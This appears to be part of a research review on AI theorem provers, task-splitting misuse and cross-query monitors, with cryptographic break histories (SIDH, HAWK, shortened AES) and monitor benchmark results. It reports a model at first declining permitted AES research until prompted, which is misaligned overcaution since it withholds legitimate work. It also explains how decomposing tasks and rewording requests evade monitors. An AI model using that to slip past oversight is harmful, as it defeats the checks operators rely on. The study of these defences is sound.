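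The experiment assumed that no honest coalition ever obtains every part of a protected task, which is especially doubtful for mathematics. Under that assumption, a monitor with information about who pools answers stopped every attack without blocking honest users. But someone translating a number theory textbook into Lean might honestly want all four lemmas behind the quadratic sieve. A monitor with a complete record of who held which lemmas would stop this person along with the attacker, unless it also had some evidence about their purposes.

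The formulas also assume that the monitor has a complete list of routes to the harmful result. It had one in the experiment because Sun and colleagues defined each task by its parts, but it may not have one for a theorem. On the other hand, the formulas assume that tasks have no parts in common, although many mathematical results share lemmas. Sharing helps the monitor because one block can disrupt several attacks. When Sun and colleagues made 80% of the parts shared, the share of matched benign requests that had to be blocked to disrupt every task fell from 17.54% to 13.41%.

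The number of honest users who want a lemma probably matters most. On the second set of tasks, when honest demand was lowest, one acceptable method limited attackers to a 39.77% success rate on the first attempt, though this rose to 84.16% with five attempts. When honest demand was highest, attackers succeeded on the first attempt at least 99.43% of the time under every acceptable method. A rare bottleneck lemma might therefore be worth monitoring even with weak evidence about who is asking. Nobody has published comparable figures for how often mathematicians request particular lemmas.

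Sun and colleagues conclude that a monitor needs outside evidence that links accounts, or a substantial obstacle to creating new identities and making repeated attempts. They suggest using payment records, reputation, rate limits and credentials that protect privacy. These could show that three accounts belong to one person, and mathematicians who keep the same account for years might be easy to recognise. But verified identities would not show that three colleagues with separate accounts share their proofs, or that one of them got the missing lemma from another company's prover.

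## Cases in which separate mathematical results combined to break cryptography

The theorems about monitors assume that someone has already listed the lemma sets that complete an attack. In practice, cryptanalysts often learn which results combine into an attack only when the attack works. Published breaks of encryption schemes show what each result looked like before anyone combined it with the others, and so what a filter or monitor could have detected at the time.

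### SIDH and the points it had to publish

SIDH lets two people who have never met agree on a secret key over a public channel. David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed it in 2011 as a post-quantum scheme, one intended to withstand the quantum computers that could break RSA. A version called SIKE entered NIST's competition for such schemes.

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + x, with a rule for adding two points on the curve to get a third. An isogeny is a map from one elliptic curve to another that respects this addition, and its degree is a whole number that measures how complicated it is. Anyone who knows the right secret number can compute an isogeny quickly, but someone who sees only the two curves has to search for it.

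The exchange starts from one public curve (de Quehen, Kutas and colleagues, 2020, *Improved torsion-point attacks on SIDH variants*). In SIKE's smallest version, Alice's secret number determines an isogeny of degree 2²¹⁶ from this curve to a new one, and Bob's determines an isogeny of degree 3¹³⁷ to another. They send each other their new curves. Alice then applies her secret to Bob's curve, Bob applies his to Alice's, and both arrive at the same curve, which gives them their shared key.

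Alice's secret number tells her how to combine two public points on the starting curve, but for the last step she needs points on Bob's curve. Bob therefore also publishes the two points to which his isogeny sends hers, so that she can combine them in the same way, and Alice does the same for him. An eavesdropper who ignored these extra points would need about √(2²¹⁶), or 2¹⁰⁸, steps to find Alice's isogeny. According to Kim and Kim (2026), in *POKEx*, nobody found a better attack on SIKE for nearly a decade.

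Researchers suspected early on that the extra points were a weakness. In 2016 Steven Galbraith and three colleagues showed that an attacker could learn a long-term key by sending altered points and watching whether the exchange succeeded. SIKE includes a standard defence against this. In 2017 Christophe Petit showed that an attacker could recover the secret from the points in some unusual variants of SIDH. His attack needed points whose order (the number of times a point must be added to itself to reach zero) exceeded p⁴, where p is the scheme's public prime, but in SIKE the order is only about √p.

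De Quehen and colleagues strengthened Petit's method. The designers of a version for groups had estimated that his attack would threaten it only if it had 400 or more participants, but the improved attack broke it with six. De Quehen and colleagues stressed that none of their attacks applied to SIKE.

### Kani's theorem and the attack of 2022

In 1997, fourteen years before SIDH existed, Ernst Kani proved a theorem about curves of genus two, which have equations such as y² = x⁵ + 1. Each such curve has an associated surface whose points can be added, much like those of an elliptic curve. Gluing two elliptic curves together also produces such a surface, and a chain of isogenies leads from it to others. Nearly all the surfaces reached this way come from genus-two curves, but a few split into two elliptic curves again. Kani's theorem gives the exact condition for the last surface in the chain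 to split.

In *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, Castryck and Decru used this condition to test guesses about Bob's secret. Suppose that Bob's isogeny has degree 3³ = 27 and that he has published what it does to points of order 2⁵ = 32. The attacker then needs a second isogeny from the starting curve, of degree 32 − 27 = 5. This is easy to find on y² = x³ + x, one of the two usual starting curves, because that curve has a symmetry that behaves like the square root of −1. The symmetry gives an isogeny of degree u² + 4v² for any whole numbers u and v that are not both zero, and u = v = 1 gives degree 5.

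The attacker glues the curve at the end of this second isogeny to Bob's curve, using the published points to match them, and follows a chain of five steps. Because 27 + 5 = 32, Kani's theorem guarantees that the final surface splits. If the points had not come from an isogeny of degree 27, the surface would almost certainly not split, since only about 10/p of these surfaces do.

The attacker can therefore guess a small part of Bob's secret, run the test on the rest of the isogeny and keep the guess that passes. In SIKE's smallest version, the secret has 137 base-3 digits, or about 2 × 10⁶⁵ possibilities. The basic method needs only about 300 tests because it can determine roughly two digits at a time.

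On a single processor core, Castryck and Decru's program broke the smallest version in 62 minutes. The largest, which aimed at NIST's highest security level, took 20 hours and 37 minutes. The program spent about 14 of those hours on the first six of the key's 239 digits.

SIKE advanced to the fourth round of NIST's competition on July 5, 2022, according to slides by Castryck and Decru (2023). On July 30, a user called Doge Protocol (2022) posted the attack, which ended SIKE's candidacy, to the competition's public forum in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*.

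Others were close to the same discovery. Just before releasing their paper, Castryck and Decru learned that Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale were pursuing related ideas. According to a footnote in *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, Maino had been working with Castryck and Decru on a loosely related project that used similar ideas. Damien Robert then extended the attack to every starting curve.

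### What a screen would have seen before the break

Suppose that a theorem prover had existed in early 2022 and that someone had asked it for the parts of this attack one by one. The parts had the following history:

| Part | Public since | What a filter would have made of it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a number as u² + 4v² with a version of Euclid's algorithm | Long before computers | Undergraduate number theory |
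| Richelot's formulas for steps between genus-two curves | Nineteenth century | Classical geometry |
| Kani's condition for splitting | 1997 | Pure mathematics with no link to any cipher |
| The extra points | 2011 | Part of SIDH's own specification |
| Attacks that used the points against altered schemes | 2017 onwards | Open cryptanalysis that left SIKE intact |

Only the last row would have looked suspicious. A filter that blocked it would have suppressed the published warnings that the extra points were dangerous but left Castryck and Decru's method available.

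The completion set was empty, since every theorem in the attack was already in print. The missing part was the observation that SIDH's public data satisfy the hypotheses of Kani's theorem, which takes about a page to check. A user who had made this observation could have asked a prover to check it, and could have disguised the request by replacing SIDH's powers of 2 and 3 with any two numbers that have no common factor. But that user would already have had the main idea of the attack and would hardly have needed the prover.

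A cross-query monitor would have had the same trouble. A watch-list could have included SIDH only from 2011 onward. Even then, a monitor with Kani's theorem and SIDH's specification in the same record would have had to detect that the theorem could be used to break SIDH, which specialists failed to see for eleven years.

Blocking Kani's theorem now would mostly hurt honest users. The theorem had no known cryptographic use before it became central to an attack, but it is now an ordinary tool for building defences. New schemes built on it include the signature scheme SQIsignHD and the encryption scheme POKÉ. Eisenträger and Scullard (2024), in *Connecting Kani's Lemma and Path-Finding in the Bruhat-Tits Tree*, also use it to compute all the isogenies from a curve to itself, a basic problem in the field.

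### HAWK and the missing symmetry

HAWK is a post-quantum signature scheme, which lets a recipient check who wrote a message. In May 2026 it was the only lattice-based scheme among the nine that NIST advanced to the third round of a later competition, according to The Hacker News (2026). In July 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that halved HAWK's effective key length.

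A lattice is a regular grid of points. HAWK uses the simplest one, whose points have whole-number coordinates, but its public key describes the grid only indirectly. In two dimensions, for example, the vectors (2, 1) and (1, 1) generate the whole square grid. Their squared lengths are 5 and 2, and their dot product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates, is 3. A public key would contain only the numbers 5, 3 and 2, and an attacker would have to find a pair of vectors that produces them. This is easy in two dimensions, but HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions meant for use, has 1,024 dimensions.

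Symmetries of the grid, which cryptographers call automorphisms, can help an attacker find short vectors. The square grid has eight, all rotations or reflections. An attacker who sees only the public key knows the one that reverses every vector, but the disguise hides most of the others. A hidden symmetry would be useful because the points it leaves in place form a lattice of lower dimension. The reflection that swaps the two axes, for example, fixes only the points on the diagonal, which form a one-dimensional lattice. The time needed to find short vectors grows exponentially with the dimension, so halving the dimension roughly halves the number of bits of security.

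Much of this was public before Claude started. Luo and colleagues had reported one unexpected symmetry in *Cryptanalysis of rank-2 module-LIP with symplectic automorphisms* (2024), and HAWK's designers had adjusted their security assumption to allow for it. The following year, van Gent and Pulles proved in their paper *HAWK* that any further symmetry would reduce recovering a HAWK key to a problem of at most half the size. They took this as evidence that further symmetries must be hard to find, but acknowledged that HAWK's underlying problem might instead be easier than assumed.

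Ludo Pulles, one of HAWK's designers, presented the theorem at NIST's conference on September 26, 2025 (Pulles 2025, *Hawk*). His slides say that any one of three things would let someone recover a private key: a supply of random symmetries, a solution to a certain problem about quaternions (a four-dimensional number system), or one new symmetry together with the solution to an easier lattice problem.

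Claude found the new symmetry. HAWK's coordinates are numbers built from a root of unity ζ, a complex number that equals 1 when raised to some power. Earlier attacks on this kind of problem used complex conjugation, which replaces ζ with 1/ζ. Claude's symmetry replaces ζ with −ζ. Straznickas and Weis show in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that the public key then determines a new lattice with half as many dimensions as the original. One of its shortest vectors records how the secret key changes under the replacement.

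The new lattice is nearly an ordinary grid. In 2023 Léo Ducas, another of HAWK's designers, had published a way to recover a disguised grid by searching in about half its dimension. Henry Bambury and Phong Nguyen had extended his analysis to some similar lattices. An attacker can use these methods to find the new lattice's shortest vectors. Each of these vectors gives a symmetry, and van Gent and Pulles's theorem converts the right symmetry into a working key. For HAWK-512, this reduces the largest search from 452 dimensions to 257.

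| Version | Estimated cost before | Estimated cost after |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a test version | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

The figures for the two larger versions count elementary logic operations, but the HAWK-256 figures, which come from Anthropic, use a different measure. Straznickas and Weis put the work previously needed to break HAWK-256 slightly lower, at 2⁶². The program recovers a HAWK-256 key in about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, while the two larger versions remain impractical to attack.

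Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the discovery took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. Several copies of the model worked together, with access to published research. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible before another made it work. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on organising the project.

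HAWK's team withdrew the scheme on July 29, 2026, a day after the announcement. They said the obvious repairs, such as doubling the parameters, would make it uncompetitive.

### Could a watch-list have caught the HAWK attack?

HAWK supports the case for a watch-list much better than SIDH does, because from mid-2025 anyone could read in a journal which piece an attacker lacked. A company that wanted to protect HAWK could have listed any method of finding a new symmetry as hazardous.

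Recognising the method in pieces would still have been difficult. One of its lemmas gives the rank of a set of 2 × 2 matrices that satisfy two linear conditions, with a one-paragraph proof in standard algebra. To detect the danger, a filter would have had to infer that the shortest of these matrices produce symmetries of HAWK's lattice. The attacker would also have needed few such lemmas, because the program that recovered the keys uses faster techniques that are not guaranteed to always work. To prove that their method always works, Straznickas and Weis had to adapt Bambury and Nguyen's argument, since Ducas's original one fails for the new lattice.

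Blocking the lemma would have caused few false positives, because it would have had few honest users, mainly HAWK's designers and reviewers. But NIST had explicitly encouraged research on this part of HAWK's security, and a block would have stopped the reviewers' work along with any attacker's. HAWK might then have become a standard with about half its claimed security.

Anthropic's researchers told the model openly what they wanted, so none of this tested a screen. But the case does show that one system can now do the reading, have the idea, write the proof and test the code, so a user would not need to bring a plan. Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, found it particularly worrying that the attack uses no fundamentally new mathematics and mainly extends well-known tools.

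Combining results this way also obscures where they came from. Straznickas and Weis thank HAWK's team for helping them attribute parts of the attack correctly, and say that AI-assisted work makes attribution harder. A monitor trying to trace a finished attack back to the results it combined would face the same difficulty.

### A faster attack on shortened AES

Anthropic's second result of July 2026 was an attack on seven rounds of AES-128, a cipher that scrambles data in ten. Cryptanalysts often study versions with fewer rounds to measure the safety margin. Like many earlier attacks, this one uses a "meet-in-the-middle" method, which computes partway through the cipher from one end, stores the results in a large table, and then looks for matches from the other end.

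The best earlier attack had to try 256 possible values at one stage before it could search the table. Claude found a fingerprint of the data that is the same for all 256, so one lookup replaces 256. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with some other improvements the attack is 200 to 800 times faster than before. It remains impractical because the attacker must persuade the key's owner to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ (4 × 10³¹) chosen messages.

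In this case, nearly all the progress came from one new idea within an existing attack. A filter could easily have recognised the result, since it makes little sense except as an attack on AES. The model at first declined to work on the problem, on the grounds that the known attacks could not be improved, and a researcher had to keep prompting it to look for something new.

The model produced the result in about a week, but two researchers then spent nearly a month checking it. Nobody can run the full attack, so they tested its components separately and ran a complete version only against a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key. Claude also found an attack that is easier to trust because it can be run. It works on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, and recovers a key in under an hour. The best earlier attack needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages.

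### The lattice papers of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic released four papers on lattice cryptography, with results that unreleased Claude models found. The main paper gives a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two post-quantum standards that NIST published in 2024.

These problems are versions of "learning with errors". The attacker receives equations that are only approximately true, such as 3x + 7y is about 9 and 5x + 2y is about 10, modulo 23. The values x = 4 and y = 6 fit, since they give 8 and 9, but so do several other pairs, and more equations would narrow the choice. Ordinary linear algebra would solve exact equations quickly, but nobody knows a fast method when there are small errors and hundreds of unknowns. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep their keys short by using "structured" versions, in which the coefficients follow an algebraic pattern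 that an attacker might exploit.

The algorithm applies to variants of the structured problems Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, according to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*. If the parameters grow in a certain way, its running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size n but far more slowly than an exponential such as 2ⁿ. Anthropic also published proofs of the main claims in Lean. The proofs matter more than usual because nobody has a quantum computer to try the algorithm on.

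An attack whose running time grows much more slowly in the long run, as keys get longer, can still be useless at real key sizes. Suppose, with invented figures, that an old attack on an n-bit key takes 2 to the power n/4 steps and a new one takes 2 to the power 10(log₂ n)². At n = 1,024, the old attack needs 2²⁵⁶ steps and the new one needs 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The new attack is faster at n = 65,536, where it needs 2²⁵⁶⁰ steps and the old one needs 2¹⁶³⁸⁴.

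The real algorithm is in a similar position. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 researchers, called the computation it requires "galactic". The panel estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would not break the smallest versions of the standards. That number has 302 digits, matching the figure in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

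One reviewer still called the result a surprise "as a theoretical matter" in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), Anthropic said it has less long-term confidence in structured lattices but more in unstructured ones, because of the other three papers. The review group expects improvements soon and considers it an open question whether they could ever threaten the actual standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

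These accounts describe the algorithm's speed and scope but not the earlier results it combines, so they do not show whether it is a case of aggregation. A filter would easily have flagged the finished algorithm, because its description names the problems it solves. But now that the algorithm is public, some lemmas that were harmless in October 2026 may be steps towards a practical attack if it can be improved, and a monitor that had approved them would need to recheck its old records.

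### Where the hazard lay

New mathematics contributed least to the SIDH attack, more to the HAWK attack and most to the AES attack. The more it contributed, the better the chance that a filter checking each output separately would have caught the attack. Such a filter would have found nothing hazardous in the parts of the SIDH attack. It might have caught the new lattice in the HAWK attack if it had expert knowledge of the 2025 theorem, and it could easily have recognised the AES fingerprint. The hazard in the SIDH attack came from combining the parts, although the last step was itself a short new idea.

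The classification depends partly on how finely one divides the work. HAWK's new lattice counts as one idea in a summary, but constructing it takes several lemmas, which a user could have requested separately.

All these combinations look more obvious in hindsight than they were. The theorems in Lean's library alone make about 40 billion pairs, and almost none of them lead to an attack. If a monitor ran a strong model on each user's record to look for dangerous combinations, and each check cost $100,000, as the HAWK attack did, checking a million requests a day would cost $100 billion a day. Searching each important scheme once for weaknesses would be far cheaper, and the company would learn which lemmas to watch for.

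Failed combinations are also easy to forget. In 2024 Yilei Chen announced a quantum algorithm for lattice problems that seemed to threaten post-quantum cryptography. Reviewers soon found a fatal mistake in its ninth step (Schneier on Security, *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis*, 2024).

A similar claim in August 2026 involved a problem that seems remote from cryptography. Simon (2026), in *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem*, claimed a fast method for a problem about the symmetries of regular polygons. Oded Regev had proved years earlier that solving this problem would also solve important lattice problems, and others had since strengthened his theorem. A correct algorithm would have completed an attack whose other parts had been public for years. Researchers had found critical errors in the algorithm by August 15, according to fprox (2026),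 in *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?*. A watch-list for lattice cryptography would have to include this polygon problem and every other problem known to be connected to lattice problems in this way, although many researchers study them for their own sake.

The record leaves out attacks that their discoverers kept secret, including the methods behind the weaknesses Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026. It also over-represents schemes under public review, such as SIKE and HAWK, because researchers have good reason to publish what they find, while a criminal who combined lemmas successfully would have no such reason.

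These cases show that harmless theorems can combine to break a cryptographic scheme, but no published account of them describes a user who requested the lemmas for an attack separately and then combined them. Castryck and Decru worked from published mathematics, and Anthropic's researchers gave their model the whole task. Evidence that users can get past a screen by splitting up a task has to come from experiments, most of which concern programs and factual questions rather than proofs.

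## Experiments on detecting tasks split across queries

Several research groups have built monitors for split tasks and measured how often they catch attackers and block harmless users. Their tests use biology questions, cyberattacks and errands for AI agents, not proofs. Splitting a forbidden task into innocent-looking parts generally raises the rate of misuse. Estimates of how well monitors detect this vary widely, largely because the tests give monitors different records and compare attackers with different kinds of harmless users.

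### What an AUC measures

A monitor usually gives each request or conversation a suspicion score, and the company acts on scores above a threshold it chooses. The AUC, short for "area under the curve", summarises how well the scores separate harmful cases from benign ones across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three harmful conversations score 9, 6 and 4, and three benign ones score 5, 3 and 2. The harmful conversation scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

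A monitor with a high AUC can still be useless. Suppose every harmful conversation scores 10, as do 5% of the benign ones, and the rest score lower. The AUC is 0.975, but no threshold catches any attack without also stopping 5% of benign conversations. The AUC also depends on which benign cases the researchers chose. If the attacks all involve cryptography, a monitor that detects only that topic would have an AUC of nearly 1 if the benign users all wanted recipes, and about 0.5 if they were all cryptographers.

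### Monitoring one user's history

For *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) created questions for testing monitors that remember earlier requests. They wanted questions that strong models could answer but refused to, and that weak models without safeguards got wrong, because otherwise an attacker would gain nothing by splitting them. A language model rewrote questions from WMDP, a public set about hazardous knowledge, into 4,800 more harmful ones. Capable models agreed on the answers to 4,042 of these, and models with safety training refused 1,227 of those. Of the refused questions, the weak models got only 50 on biology and some on cybersecurity wrong.

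The monitor then had to distinguish parts of the refused questions from parts of the original WMDP questions, which commercial models answer freely. Llama Guard 3, a small safety classifier that judged one prompt at a time, did little better than guessing on split questions, with an AUC of 0.60 compared with 0.71 for jailbreaks. After further training on a fifth of the test prompts, it reached 0.76 for split questions and 0.89 for jailbreaks. This training gave the defender an advantage, since a real company might have no labelled examples of the attack it faces.

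Storing a user's earlier suspicious requests improved detection. A monitor that read only the latest requests failed when many harmless ones had followed the suspicious ones. Brown and colleagues kept up to 30 of the most suspicious requests from a history of 10 to 400 and had a language model judge them together. This raised the AUC of Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, from 0.71 to 0.86. The retrained Llama Guard improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the benefit depended on how well the model could reason about the stored requests. False alarms still rose considerably when harmless requests made up most of an attacker's history.

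This design would probably work less well for textbook lemmas, because it keeps only requests that look suspicious individually.

### Monitoring one conversation

In 2025 Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues released DecomposedHarm, a collection of harmful tasks rewritten as sequences of innocent-looking requests. They proposed a sequential monitor, which rereads all the user's requests after each new one, estimates the probability of a harmful purpose and stops the conversation if the estimate passes a threshold. They tested ten language models as monitors. A small model given worked examples or told to reason step by step did better than more expensive reasoning models. Adding unrelated harmless requests made the attacks harder to recognise.

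Chen and colleagues counted an alarm as correct if it came no later than the request that made the harmful goal achievable, so a monitor that flagged the first request got full credit. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested timing more strictly. They took 582 harmful and 583 benign sequences from DecomposedHarm and had a language model write the assistant's side of each conversation, including made-up results of the assistant's actions. The harmful sequences had three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven. The full benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts. Many of them involve prompt injection, a different threat in which the malicious instruction arrives in something the assistant reads, such as an email.

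Each harmful transcript has a "harm window", which runs from the assistant's first commitment to a harmful act to the act that achieves the attacker's goal. In one example, the assistant drafts a fake security email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and mails stolen financial data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 14 would be too early and one at message 71 too late.

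Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations. These are the results on split tasks for four that used the same language model, Gemma 4, and could flag at most 10% of benign transcripts:

| What the monitor judged | AUC | Harmful transcripts flagged | First alarm inside the harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant's current message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The purpose of the whole conversation so far | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
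| The assistant's latest action, given the conversation so far | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious quotations that a first model had selected | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

The results in the last column are optimistic because they use whichever threshold gave the best timing on the test data. With a threshold fixed in advance, the third monitor's share fell from 43% to 21%. The 10% limit is also loose for a commercial service. When Pramod and colleagues tightened it to 2%, five of the six combinations of the three main monitors and two kinds of attack had no usable threshold.

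Nearly all the badly timed alarms were early. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of them and found that 18 concerned preparation, such as drafting a deceptive message or looking up a target. Two concerned acts that were already harmful, and one had no basis. An early alarm can help against a real attacker, but people with honest purposes also do many kinds of preparation. In a mathematical attack, every lemma is preparation, and the user takes the harmful step elsewhere. An alarm would have to come before the prover released the last lemma in the completion set, since the company can't take back a proof.

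A monitor with no memory, shown in the first row of the table, reached an AUC of 0.90. This suggests that many of these tasks, unlike a set of textbook lemmas, contain at least one step that looks bad by itself, such as sending a fraudulent email.

### Monitoring many accounts

Both these tests let the monitor see all of an attacker's requests together. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that doesn't rely on this assumption and groups requests by content, whichever account they come from. A standard monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then converts the request's text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together, and adds the request to the nearest existing group or starts a new one. If the request is suspicious enough, or its group has accumulated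 enough evidence from different sessions, a second model reads the group's most suspicious entries together and decides whether to refuse. The system adds negligible time for about 99% of traffic.

Brown and colleagues hid 50 attacks among ordinary records of coding agents and web chats. Each attack was a security exercise that one AI agent divided among others in separate accounts. With ten benign conversations for every attacking one, the new monitor caught 81–87% of attacks and refused something in 2.4–3.1% of benign conversations. A standard monitor that judged each conversation separately caught 75% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 2.7%.

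The results were worse when attacks were rarer. With 100 benign conversations for every attacking one, the new monitor caught 66% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 1.47%, compared with 55% for the standard monitor at the same rate. In a stream of 272 attacking and 27,200 benign conversations, that rate means interrupting about 400 benign ones. An attack counted as caught once the monitor refused any of its requests, even though a real attacker might try again.

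Six testers then spent two months attacking the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked. They found that changing vocabulary could scatter one attack across several groups. Ambiguous requests also stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the design in response, but say it still does not solve distributed misuse.

Grouping queries by content works when the parts of a task resemble one another and look at least slightly suspicious. The parts of a cyberattack, for example, often share a target or a set of files. The lemmas behind the quadratic sieve come from number theory and linear algebra, so they would probably fall into different groups, and rewording them could spread them across even more groups.

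### Why good scores do not contradict the theorems

The theorems about cross-query monitors are pessimistic when the service can't link an attacker's accounts and honest users send the same requests as the attacker. The 2025 benchmark, DecomposedHarm and the 2026 monitor don't test these two conditions together. The 2025 benchmark assumes that the company can trace every request to one user, and DecomposedHarm puts the whole attack in one conversation. The 2026 monitor works across unlinked accounts, but few of the users in its benign traffic were trying to do what the attackers' agents were doing. Sun and colleagues, whose experiment did combine both conditions, point out that earlier successes came from monitors with access to the history in which the answers were combined.

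The choice of benign examples can greatly change the result. Pramod and colleagues used ordinary tasks with several steps as benign transcripts, but they also made a harder comparison set by copying 548 harmful transcripts up to the first harmful act and ending each with the assistant refusing. The monitor that judged the purpose of the whole conversation had an AUC of 0.96 against ordinary tasks but only 0.59 against these copies, partly because it treated the refusal as further evidence of bad intent. The monitor that judged the assistant's latest action fell from 0.95 to 0.83, and it flagged 47% of the copies at a threshold that flagged no more than 10% of ordinary tasks.

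These copies show that much of the original score came from recognising what the conversation was about. They are not honest requests, though, since the user is still pursuing a harmful goal. For a theorem prover, the corresponding comparison would be between an attacker and a mathematician who wants the same lemmas.

### A test with mathematical questions

The closest experiment on mathematics concerns distillation, a different kind of misuse. Someone collects a model's answers and trains a cheaper model to imitate them, sometimes spreading the questions over many accounts. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested whether a monitor could detect this from the questions alone. Each week, the monitor searched for a group of accounts whose questions, taken together, were unusual compared with past weeks.

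Khilar added 50 simulated accounts to real chatbot traffic and had them send questions from a set of mathematics problems. Khilar's monitor detected them in 93% of the 24 weeks used to develop it, with a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, while monitors that examined one account at a time caught almost nothing. However, harmless groups that used three or ten accounts to work through GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, triggered the alarm in 79–80% of weeks, because the monitor detected unusual shared topics whatever the group's purpose.

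A theorem in the same paper shows why this is hard to fix. Suppose that in a share π of weeks, an honest group sends questions with exactly the same statistical pattern as the attackers'. If the monitor may raise false alarms in at most a share α of weeks, it can detect the attackers in at most α/π of weeks. With an honest group in one week out of ten and a false-alarm limit of 1%, the monitor can detect the attackers in at most 10% of weeks.

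A team translating a textbook into Lean would look much like one of these groups. The attackers in Khilar's main test were also unusually easy to spot because they made up 14–50% of the monitored accounts. When they made up 2.5% or less, no version of the monitor caught them reliably while keeping false alarms near the intended rate.

### The missing test with lemmas

Nobody seems to have published a test of a monitor on mathematical lemmas or on the users of a theorem prover. One reason may be that benchmarks tend to start from questions that models refuse. Brown and colleagues report that none of their difficult mathematics questions met their 2025 criteria for difficulty and refusal. Work on provers for cryptography has addressed other risks. The ethics appendix of *ShannonProver* (2026), a system that automates formal proofs about cryptographic schemes, warns that users may mistake an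 accepted proof for a guarantee about a deployed system.

A test with lemmas would have to start from a known attack instead of a refused question. The attack on HAWK is a better candidate than the one on SIDH because it needed new mathematics. A planner like Goedel-Architect's could divide the attack into self-contained lemmas, and researchers would then check that these form a completion set for a fixed prover and budget. A monitor trained after July 2026 may have had the attack in its training data, so it could recognise the lemmas from memory even if it couldn't detect a new danger. The test would therefore need an older monitor or an unpublished attack.

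Each lemma would also need matched benign requests, for example from students, contributors to Mathlib and researchers in neighbouring fields. The matching could be more exact in Lean than for ordinary questions, because a prover could check that each version of a lemma follows easily from the other. Sun and colleagues provide a useful safeguard against monitors that only learn an attacker's style. They repeatedly changed which of the matching requests supplied the attacker's answer and treated the others as honest use, so no wording always belonged to the attacker.

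Some honest users in the experiment should request many or all of the lemmas. *Ax-Prover* (2025) describes cryptography researchers who divide up a problem and choose the proof strategy themselves, while the prover handles the details in Lean. A long series of separate lemmas about one scheme may therefore be normal professional work.

The test would have to count both the attacks that succeed and the matched benign requests that the monitor refuses. Researchers should measure these errors when the monitor sees one request, one account or several unlinked accounts, and again when users can retry after a refusal.

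Such a test would need many independent attacks, not just many lemmas. Khilar notes that zero false alarms in 960 samples of traffic would put the rate below about 0.3% if the samples were independent, but they came from only 24 weeks, so the true rate could be as high as 12%. Similarly, twenty lemmas from one attack count as a single case. If a monitor stopped all of ten separate attacks, its true success rate could still be as low as 74% at the 95% confidence level.

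The most useful measurement would be how much more often the monitor blocks attackers' requests than honest requests for the same lemmas. Sun and colleagues found almost no difference for code. A large difference for lemmas would mean that something in the requests, such as their order or level of generality, indicates their purpose, and the honest-user argument would be weaker for mathematics than for code.

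## How laboratories and governments have restricted hazardous mathematics

### The review scheme of 1981

In the late 1970s, university researchers began publishing important work on cryptography, including RSA, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) lost its near-monopoly on the subject. Its director, Bobby Ray Inman, argued that open publication endangered the agency's work of breaking foreign codes and protecting American ones. After reading a paper, a foreign government might replace a cipher that the NSA could break, or find a weakness in one that Americans used.

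The first attempts to restrict cryptography research caused an outcry. In 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, warned an engineers' society that presenting cryptographic work at international meetings might violate arms-export rules. The next year George Davida of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee tried to patent an encryption device, and the government placed a secrecy order on it, which it withdrew after protests. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, asked for talks with the universities, and the American Council on Education, an association of colleges, formed the Public Cryptography Study Group.

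The group's report of February 1981 proposed a voluntary review in which authors would send the NSA their cryptography manuscripts before publication. The agency would say what it wanted changed or left out and, as far as it could, explain why. An advisory committee would consider disagreements, but an author could always publish anyway. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He thought restraints would discourage research that the public needed, and that the NSA should do its job by staying ahead of other countries.

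Some researchers sent in their papers, but the scheme never became compulsory, and cryptography grew into an international field in which most authors published without asking. In 1989 Xerox withheld a paper on fast encryption by its researcher Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected. Copies had already gone to reviewers, and the activist John Gilmore obtained one and posted it on the internet.

Unlike a per-output filter, the NSA's reviewers could remember earlier manuscripts and compare them with secret results. But they would have received only papers that their authors considered cryptography, so they would not have seen Kani's 1997 theorem, which researchers later used to break SIDH.

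### OpenAI's restriction on its own staff

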